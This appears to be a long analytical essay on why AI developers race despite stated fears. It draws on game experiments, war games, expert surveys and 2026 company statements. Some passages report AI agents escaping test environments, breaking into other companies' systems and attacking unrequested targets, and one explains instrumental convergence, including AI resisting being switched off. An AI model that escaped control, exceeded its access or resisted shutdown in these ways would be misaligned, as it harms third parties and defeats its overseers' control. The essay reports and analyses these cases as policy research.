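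The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a member who buys none saves €6 but misses out on €0.75 in chip payments and loses €15 in the disaster. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group needs 200 chips to be safe. A member who then buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the missed chip payment. The chance of disaster rises by one percentage point, which costs that member only €0.15 on average. Each member therefore has a reason to hold back, although all would be far better off if everyone bought 20 chips.

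The narrower the range, the more each missing chip adds to the danger. Full cooperation is an equilibrium when

range of possible thresholds ≤ loss from disaster / net cost of the last chip,

which here means a range of at most 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on both sides of this line, again with ten groups in each version.

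| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, every group met disaster. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they presumably come from the same groups, and the new evidence is in the three rows between them.

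In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, narrowing the range in which the tipping point might lie from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid catastrophe. More knowledge helped only when the range narrowed to 10, which turned the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The researchers warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may narrow the range too little or come too late.

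In AI, the corresponding unknown is how capable a system can become before its makers lose control of it. The pacing model discussed earlier assumes that firms know this threshold. If they don't, the ignorance and incentive diagnoses can both be right. Everyone in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had the same information and nobody underestimated the danger, but their shared uncertainty about the threshold gave each of them a reason to hold back chips.

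The size of the disaster still matters, because cooperation can survive a wider range of possible thresholds when the loss is larger. By the formula above, the students would still be in a stag hunt with a range of 100 to 200 if each stood to lose €95 or more. Developers who count their own deaths as a loss, and not only missed profits, might therefore be in a stag hunt even though nobody knows where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large.

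Uncertainty about AI is also of a worse kind, because experts disagree about the probabilities themselves, whereas the student players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the probabilities. It helped when players signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage.

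These climate games are not races, because the students won no prize for contributing less than the others. AI developers stand to gain from getting ahead of their rivals, which gives them an extra reason to defect.

### War games

Intelligence Rising is a board game about the AI race in which players argue, bargain and threaten one another. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), there are typically four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. The teams divide limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safer, and a moderator guides them through the consequences. After overseeing 43 games over four years, the game's facilitators reported that teams repeatedly reached international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain.

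TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Later, with human-level AI within reach, no team spent anything on safety research that turn. The moderator told the teams that a catastrophe was now inevitable unless they worked together. The teams kept racing, each suspicious of the others' intentions. In the game, one team released a powerful model in 2027 without being sure it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity.

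The extinction at the end of the game is not evidence about AI, because the designers wrote the rules that produced it. TIME notes that the rules assume extremely powerful AI is only a few years away and very likely to be dangerous. The players' choices are slightly better evidence, because they neglected safety after hearing how dangerous that was, and nothing in the rules forced them to.

Even so, facilitated games are weak evidence of what governments and companies would do. The moderator wants to teach the players something, and in Paris the aim was to convey urgency. Players face no real consequences for their choices, so they may take risks to see what happens. They may also play a superpower as they imagine one behaves, in which case the result reflects a common belief about races. There are no comparable games with a lower danger or an agreement that is easier to check, so nobody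 can tell which feature made the players race.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that White House officials began similar exercises in 2022, acting out how the United States and China might behave in an AI race. He would not say how the exercises ended.

### Where the designs agree

The experiments differ in how closely people followed their incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg's students changed their behaviour sharply where the theory predicted they would. The racers in the two-player experiment played much the same at 60 and 90 percent, although the equilibrium is different. The results may differ because the students had five practice games and could announce their intentions, while the racers had to guess their rivals' plans from their moves.

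In all of these designs, people who know about a danger often run into it anyway, and their expectations of one another strongly influence whether they do. The students mostly kept their promises when each could see that the others had good reason to keep theirs. Without that reason, they stopped holding back, even though they all knew the disaster would be just as bad.

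## Surveys of researchers and security officials, and why beliefs may follow interests

The researchers told the players in those experiments the odds. AI developers and officials have to estimate the odds themselves, and they may get them wrong. Because nobody knows the true risk, a survey can't show that anyone's estimate is too low, but it can show whether people close to the race think the danger is small. At least some of them must think so if the ignorance diagnosis is right.

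### What AI researchers believe

The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One version of a question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Another question asked about a future in which AI outperforms people at every task, and 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

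In the threshold model discussed earlier, restraint becomes possible once the risk passes 10 percent, if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. A developer who shared the median view would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and one who shared the mean view would be in a stag hunt. Ordinary disagreement among experts therefore seems wide enough to change which game a developer is in, though the comparison is loose because the model covers only the risk that the winner loses control.

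The wording of the questions may raise the estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have made the method look weaker than it is. The estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard began, its audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question.

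A group at University College London asked AI researchers about their worries rather than asking for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and got 4,260 usable replies. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. Malicious use and misuse were the most common answers, at about 10 percent each. In response to another question, 87 percent said AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks.

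O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. It doesn't contradict the earlier survey, though, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The answers also date from June and July 2024, a long time ago in this field. Researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5 percent against 1 percent), so more researchers might name one of them now if that belief has spread.

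A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered racing itself. The researchers questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their ratings over several rounds. Competitive dynamics, meaning an AI race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities as the most severe of 24 risks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6 percent if everyone carried on as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since $100 billion in losses was enough.

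The experts also rated a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". Five risks stayed above 10 percent, and competitive dynamics was not among them, so the panel apparently considers racing one of the more fixable problems. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments but judged users and the public the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch misaligned incentives.

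There is little evidence from China. Of the researchers in the University College London survey who gave a country, about 8 percent worked in China, but the published results do not report their answers separately, and the questionnaire was only in English. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Lawfare reports that in a KPMG survey of the general public, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

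An American official would be mistaken to conclude from these figures that China will never slow down. Researchers worldwide are just as positive about AI's overall benefits, and many of them also see a real chance of extinction. None of these surveys asked Chinese officials how much risk they see or whether they would pause if the United States did.

### Do people who know more worry more?

If ignorance drives the race, the experts who know most about AI safety should be the most worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found this pattern among 111 AI experts. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. The survey went to about 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and one in ten replied.

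Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to win at trading would both do worse if somebody turned them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. Only 21 percent of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract describes the 21 percent as everyone who had heard of it, which its detailed results contradict.)

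About 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those least familiar with safety ideas were the most likely to think the risks are overstated. They were also more likely to believe that people can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves. Of the experts who didn't know about *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, 41 percent believed this, compared with 15 percent of those who did.

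Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but the correlation between familiarity and worry doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry. Worried people have more reason to read about safety, and another belief, such as that very powerful AI is close, could lead to both the worry and the reading. The questions also test knowledge of one research community's vocabulary, and people who find that community's arguments unconvincing are less likely to join it.

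The safety researchers could account for much of the pattern. There were only about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and they rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated far more strongly than anyone else. The correlation between agreeing with that claim and familiarity with instrumental convergence was only −0.23. By a rough calculation, if the safety researchers scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred experts.

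Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether learning causes worry. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the same statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak substitute for knowing a field. The study therefore does not show how much worry real learning would produce.

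### Security officials who think the risk is too high

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries, and 87 percent had served in government, typically for about ten years.

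In the survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The survey also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions.

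| Respondent's estimate of the risk | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above the most they would accept | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range as the most they would accept | 9 | 16% |
| Below the most they would accept | 22 | 39% |

Across the first two rows, 61 percent of respondents put the risk at or above their own limit for pursuing American leadership. The 45 percent in the first row were over their limit. People in the second row could be on either side of theirs, because the answers were ranges rather than exact numbers.

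This supports the view that misaligned incentives drive the race. These people know how American security policy works and think the risk outweighs the value of leading in AI. Their country is pursuing the lead anyway, which their own ignorance of the danger can't explain.

Like the Alphabet directors in the earlier example, they might still oppose stopping alone if they expected China to go ahead regardless. The question about acceptable risk didn't mention what China would do, so we can't tell from it how many respondents think this way. Other answers are consistent with this reasoning, though. More than half expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the two countries, and 61 percent wanted arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while only 10 percent opposed them.

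The survey supports the incentive diagnosis less strongly than the headline suggests. Many respondents had left government, and the officials who now set policy may be less worried than they are. The group as a whole also did not demand caution. When asked to weigh the speed of development against safety, 32 percent leaned towards safety, 29 percent leaned towards speed, and 38 percent wanted a balance.

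Respondents' answers fit the ignorance diagnosis much better when they described the biggest gap in their community's understanding of AI. They complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and of a policy community that could not tell hype from reality. Many thought their colleagues underestimated the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others thought their colleagues overestimated what AI could do today, and one said that leaders had focused too much on risk. So better information would not push every official in the same direction.

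Respondents attributed part of this ignorance to the interests of AI companies. The government cannot test advanced AI systems independently, so it relies on what the companies selling them say. One respondent warned that this lets companies shape policy in ways that put profit ahead of the public. In that case, officials hold false beliefs, as the ignorance diagnosis claims, but they hold them because the companies profit from those beliefs.

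The sample probably overstates how worried American security officials are. The Institute invited 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, and people who care about AI risk were more likely to accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. But Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey closed just before news broke that an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. The same people might give higher numbers today.

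### Beliefs that pay

Beliefs and incentives, described so far as separate causes, overlap in a *motivated belief*, which a person holds partly because it is comfortable or profitable. An AI developer with such a belief would sincerely underestimate the danger, but would do so because of what it stood to gain.

An experiment on bargaining shows how quickly beliefs can follow interests. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When other students learned their roles only after reading the file, the gap in predictions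 more than halved and only 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. Someone who joins an AI company before reading the case for stopping is in the same position as the students who knew their roles before reading the file.

People can also make it easier to stick with a profitable choice by not finding out its effects. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one player choose between getting $6 while an anonymous partner got $1 and both getting $5. When players could see these amounts, 74 percent chose the equal split.

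In another version, players could see that they would get $6 for one option and $5 for the other, but not what their partner would get. A coin flip had decided whether the partner's amounts were the same as before or swapped, so the $6 option might be better for both. Players could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent did not. Among players whose hidden amounts matched the first version, only 38 percent chose the equal split, so about half of the apparent generosity disappeared when people could avoid knowing whether they were being selfish.

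These groups were small, with fewer than 20 players behind each of the two figures for equal splits, but later work found the same tendency. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled experiments of this type with 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent avoided the information. This suggests that an AI developer that can decide whether to run a dangerous-capability test may prefer not to run it, and that an adviser it is free to ignore won't help much. A legally required test with results that others can see removes that choice.

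The player in that game harms only the partner, whereas an AI disaster could also kill the developers who caused it. People might still choose not to know about a threat to their own lives, and the economist Roland Bénabou explains why in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, people working on a shared project receive bad news about it and can either accept it or put it out of their minds. Accepting it allows them to stop making things worse, but it also means living with the expectation of whatever harm the others will cause.

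As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose five developers are building something dangerous, and each adds 2 to the loss that all of them will suffer. If all five carry on, each loses 10. Dreading a loss in advance is 30 percent as bad as the loss itself, and someone who ignores the news feels no dread.

| One developer's total payoff | The other four stop | The other four carry on |
|---|---|---|
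| **Faces the news and stops** | 0 | −8 − 2.4 = −10.4 |
| **Ignores the news and carries on** | −2 | −10 |

If the others stop, a developer does better by facing the news. If they carry on, facing it prevents a loss of 2 but causes 2.4 of dread, so the developer does better by ignoring it. This is a stag hunt in beliefs as well as in actions, because either all five developers are realistic or all five are in denial. Bénabou calls the second outcome "mutually assured delusion". It becomes easier to sustain as the number of developers grows, because each one can prevent less of the harm by stopping. With five developers, denial is worthwhile only if dread is at least 25 percent as bad as the loss. With ten, the threshold falls to about 11 percent. His full model also includes the pleasure of hoping that the project will succeed, which makes denial even more tempting.

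If AI developers are like this, evidence alone might not persuade them while the race continues. They would be more willing to accept it after their rivals had visibly stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares expect understanding to lead to an agreement, but in Bénabou's model the agreement can come first. The model shows that denial among AI developers could sustain itself, but nobody has measured how much dread they avoid by being optimistic, so it is not known whether it does.

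### The most optimistic of five developers

A group can act on too low an estimate of the danger even when nobody's judgment is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several people share a goal and any one of them can take a step that affects everyone. Each person judges whether the step would do more good than harm, and the one who takes it will usually be the one who has overestimated its value the most.

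Suppose five developers could each release the same powerful system, and releasing it would do harm, with a value of −1. None of them knows this. Each makes an honest estimate that is right on average but has a random error, with a standard deviation of 1, and each releases the system if its estimate is above zero. Their estimates might be −2.1, −1.4, −1.0, −0.5 and +0.3. The average is −0.94, close to the true value, but the fifth developer still releases the system because its own estimate is above zero.

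A single developer would make this mistake 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent.

| Who can release the harmful system | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| One developer, acting alone | 16% |
| Any of five | 58% |
| Any of five, if self-interest adds 0.5 to every estimate | 84% |
| Any of five, if their errors are half as large | 11% |
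| Five, if a majority has to agree | 3% |

Halving the errors here cuts the risk from 58 to 11 percent, so better information helps a great deal even if no one's incentives change. A majority vote reduces the risk even more and would rarely block a beneficial release. If the release were worth +1 instead of −1, a majority would still approve it 97 percent of the time.

The most optimistic developer could also protect everyone by asking why the other four have held back. Suppose that, before anyone studied the system, values of −1 and +1 were equally likely. A developer whose estimate is +0.5 would reasonably be 73 percent confident that release is good. If it then learns that four equally competent developers made their own estimates and all decided against release, its confidence should fall below 1 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend deferring in this way and call it the principle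 of conformity. But nearly every developer has to follow it. If four of the five defer and one does not, there is still a 16 percent chance that the fifth releases the system.

AI developers differ from this example in three ways. They read the same papers and hire from the same places, so their errors are probably similar, and five developers who all make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one. Developers that hold back may also have no system to release, in which case their restraint isn't evidence about the danger. Finally, the example leaves out competition, which makes the curse worse in a real race. Once the most optimistic developer moves, the more cautious ones have a reason to follow even though their estimates haven't changed, so everyone's incentives would sustain a race that one developer's error started.

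### Insiders who report high risks

Many people at AI companies say the danger is large, though they would say it was small if their beliefs closely followed their interests. It is hard to see how wishful thinking would lead anyone to a belief that condemns their own work. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and puts the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent. He also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter about pacing development, and some of the companies' executives have also given alarming figures.

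This is good evidence that AI workers don't simply believe whatever pays them, but weaker evidence against a milder bias. Journalists quote the employees with the highest estimates rather than typical ones, and Irving no longer works for either company. Typical staff may be less worried. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI. These differences may have nothing to do with self-interest, since worried people may avoid such jobs. The 18 or so industry staff in Field's sample were also more likely than the academics to reject the claim that safety work wastes time.

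Employees who give high estimates of the risk can also hold a different comfortable belief, that their own company reduces it. An employee who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of extinction can stay in the job with a clear conscience by believing that the chance would be 52 percent if the company were not in the race. Keeping the salary depends much more on believing in that two-point difference than on the overall estimate. The difference is also harder to check. In Tan's model, a developer's belief that its own AI is safer than its rival's gives it an extra reason to go first. None of these surveys asked AI workers how much their own company increases or reduces the risk.

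## What AI companies have said and done as their stated fears grew

A company's conduct is better evidence of what keeps it racing than its survey answers, because slowing down loses it time to its rivals and answering a survey does not. Between 2023 and December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies became far more openly worried. If false beliefs had kept them racing, they should have slowed down as they learned more, whereas incentives should have led them to carry on while asking for limits that bind everyone. They slowed down a little and asked for extensive limits of this kind.

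### From a warning to a request

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a slowdown. An open letter that spring had called for a pause on the largest AI experiments, but the leading companies continued theirs and wrote safety plans instead. Anthropic published the first plan in September 2023, and more than 16 companies had committed to such plans by the Paris AI summit in early 2025. At the time of the summit, Anthropic said that governments should enforce openness about the plans.

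At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis said they would prefer slower progress than they expected, and Hassabis added that slowing down would require coordination. A few days later, Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

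On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It also disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company, apparently Anthropic, as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer in a stag hunt would make that offer sincerely, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would make it only if it planned to break it.

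In July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training.

Later that month, employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to pace AI progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

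The signatories wanted the option to buy time but did not ask anyone to use it yet, a narrower request than much of the coverage suggested. People who thought AI was advancing at the right speed could have signed alongside people who wanted to stop the next day. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also hoped that companies would begin designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

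### An autumn of warnings

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large advance in science, coding and cybersecurity. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates his concern to a night in mid-2023, when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. They stayed at the office wondering how to alert people, and OpenAI then spent three years building those machines.

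Pachocki also promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, though he thought broader intervention was needed too. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, praises the warning but questions OpenAI's research priorities. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this a low priority because it considers self-improving AI and automated safety research more urgent. Mowshowitz would prefer AI that is better at mathematics and worse at improving itself, and he blames competition for pushing companies the other way.

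Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that he thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company.

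On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Training would continue, but companies would have enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Under his plan, evaluators would first work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and then their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI division and xAI said they agreed that progress should slow.

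On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block dangerous training runs, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also defended competition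 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that it drives progress and keeps power from becoming concentrated, and said that building smarter AI is imperative.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI halted training again in late September after its AI agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) adds that agents had escaped a secure test environment the weekend before. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It resumed on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause, with the training of its most advanced models cut off from the internet, according to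 KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. That is probably true, since its rivals kept working. But each of OpenAI's pauses followed a specific failure that it had to fix, and by September lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, so a company that cared only about its reputation might also have paused.

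Anthropic's delay was different because no accident forced it. Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off *pretraining* its next model, the first stage of building it, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

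Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate how much both steps slow AI. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so it loses far less than six weeks of progress. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the transition to very advanced AI would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

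Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. Delaying one model could be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, which might lose its place to OpenAI, but dangerous AI could still arrive almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

Some readers doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) started a discussion in which one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a set of models and would have moved on to the later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

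Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's first public sale of shares, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale, and its shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the training delay. A share sale gives a company money to spend on computing power and shareholders who want it to grow, though it doesn't by itself make AI more dangerous. AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, so both companies had just seen investors react badly to the prospect of restraint.

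| Step | What the company gave up |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's second pause | Less than two weeks of training its most capable models |
| OpenAI's delayed share sale | Earlier access to public investors' money |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Six weeks on one model, or a few days of overall progress by Lifland's estimate |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About two weeks on the way to automated AI research, if Anthropic keeps it up |

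Both companies also released new flagship models in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. These launches don't prove that the warnings were insincere, because pacing as Amodei defines it allows new models as long as the precautions keep up. Releases are also a poor measure of speed. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of both companies believe their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company that withholds a model but uses it to build the next one is still racing, and the 14-day wait is the only step in the table that directly restricts such use.

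### New evidence or old pressure

Amodei's account of his change of mind seems to support the ignorance diagnosis. He writes that he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic then acted alone in a way it had not before. It had already called in June for a way to pause, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the first reason must have contributed to his change of mind.

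However, he had mostly changed his mind about how much a pause would help, not about whether AI is dangerous. He had already put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models misbehave in ways worth studying, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This change is consistent with Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and slow down near the end.

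This explanation is plausible but convenient, because it implies that Anthropic was right to go at full speed for as long as doing so helped it grow. Outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a motivated belief. Safety researchers could also have used extra time before 2026 to improve security or write rules, neither of which requires a model that can deceive anyone.

Altman and Pachocki fit a weaker version of the ignorance diagnosis, since both knew about the danger for years. Pachocki writes that racing forward at all costs seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", and Altman said he felt the July breach viscerally. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a person can apparently state a risk without acting as if it were real. The events of 2026 make this claim easier to test, because OpenAI twice stopped training after an incident but had not done so after years of abstract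 warnings. However, OpenAI also needed to repair its security, which explains the pauses equally well and fits its quick return to training better.

The letter supports the incentive diagnosis, because people who understood the technology as well as anyone wrote in it that competition kept them from slowing down alone. The gap between Amodei's view and Anthropic's actions also supports it. He thinks a year or two of extra time would greatly reduce the risk, but on its own Anthropic delayed one model by six weeks and promised two-week waits. If it would delay for the rest of that time only if its rivals did too, then incentives account for most of the gap.

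A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why a company that understood the danger might refuse to stop alone. Suppose things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first and 60 percent of the time if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67 percent if it competes and 60 percent if it leaves, so leaving looks like the worse choice.

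The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make anyone else move faster. If it speeds up the race enough to lower every company's chance of success by ten percentage points, the overall figure drops to about 57 percent, and Anthropic should have left the race. The break-even point is a drop of just under seven points. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic's leaders have an incentive to judge both in the company's favor.

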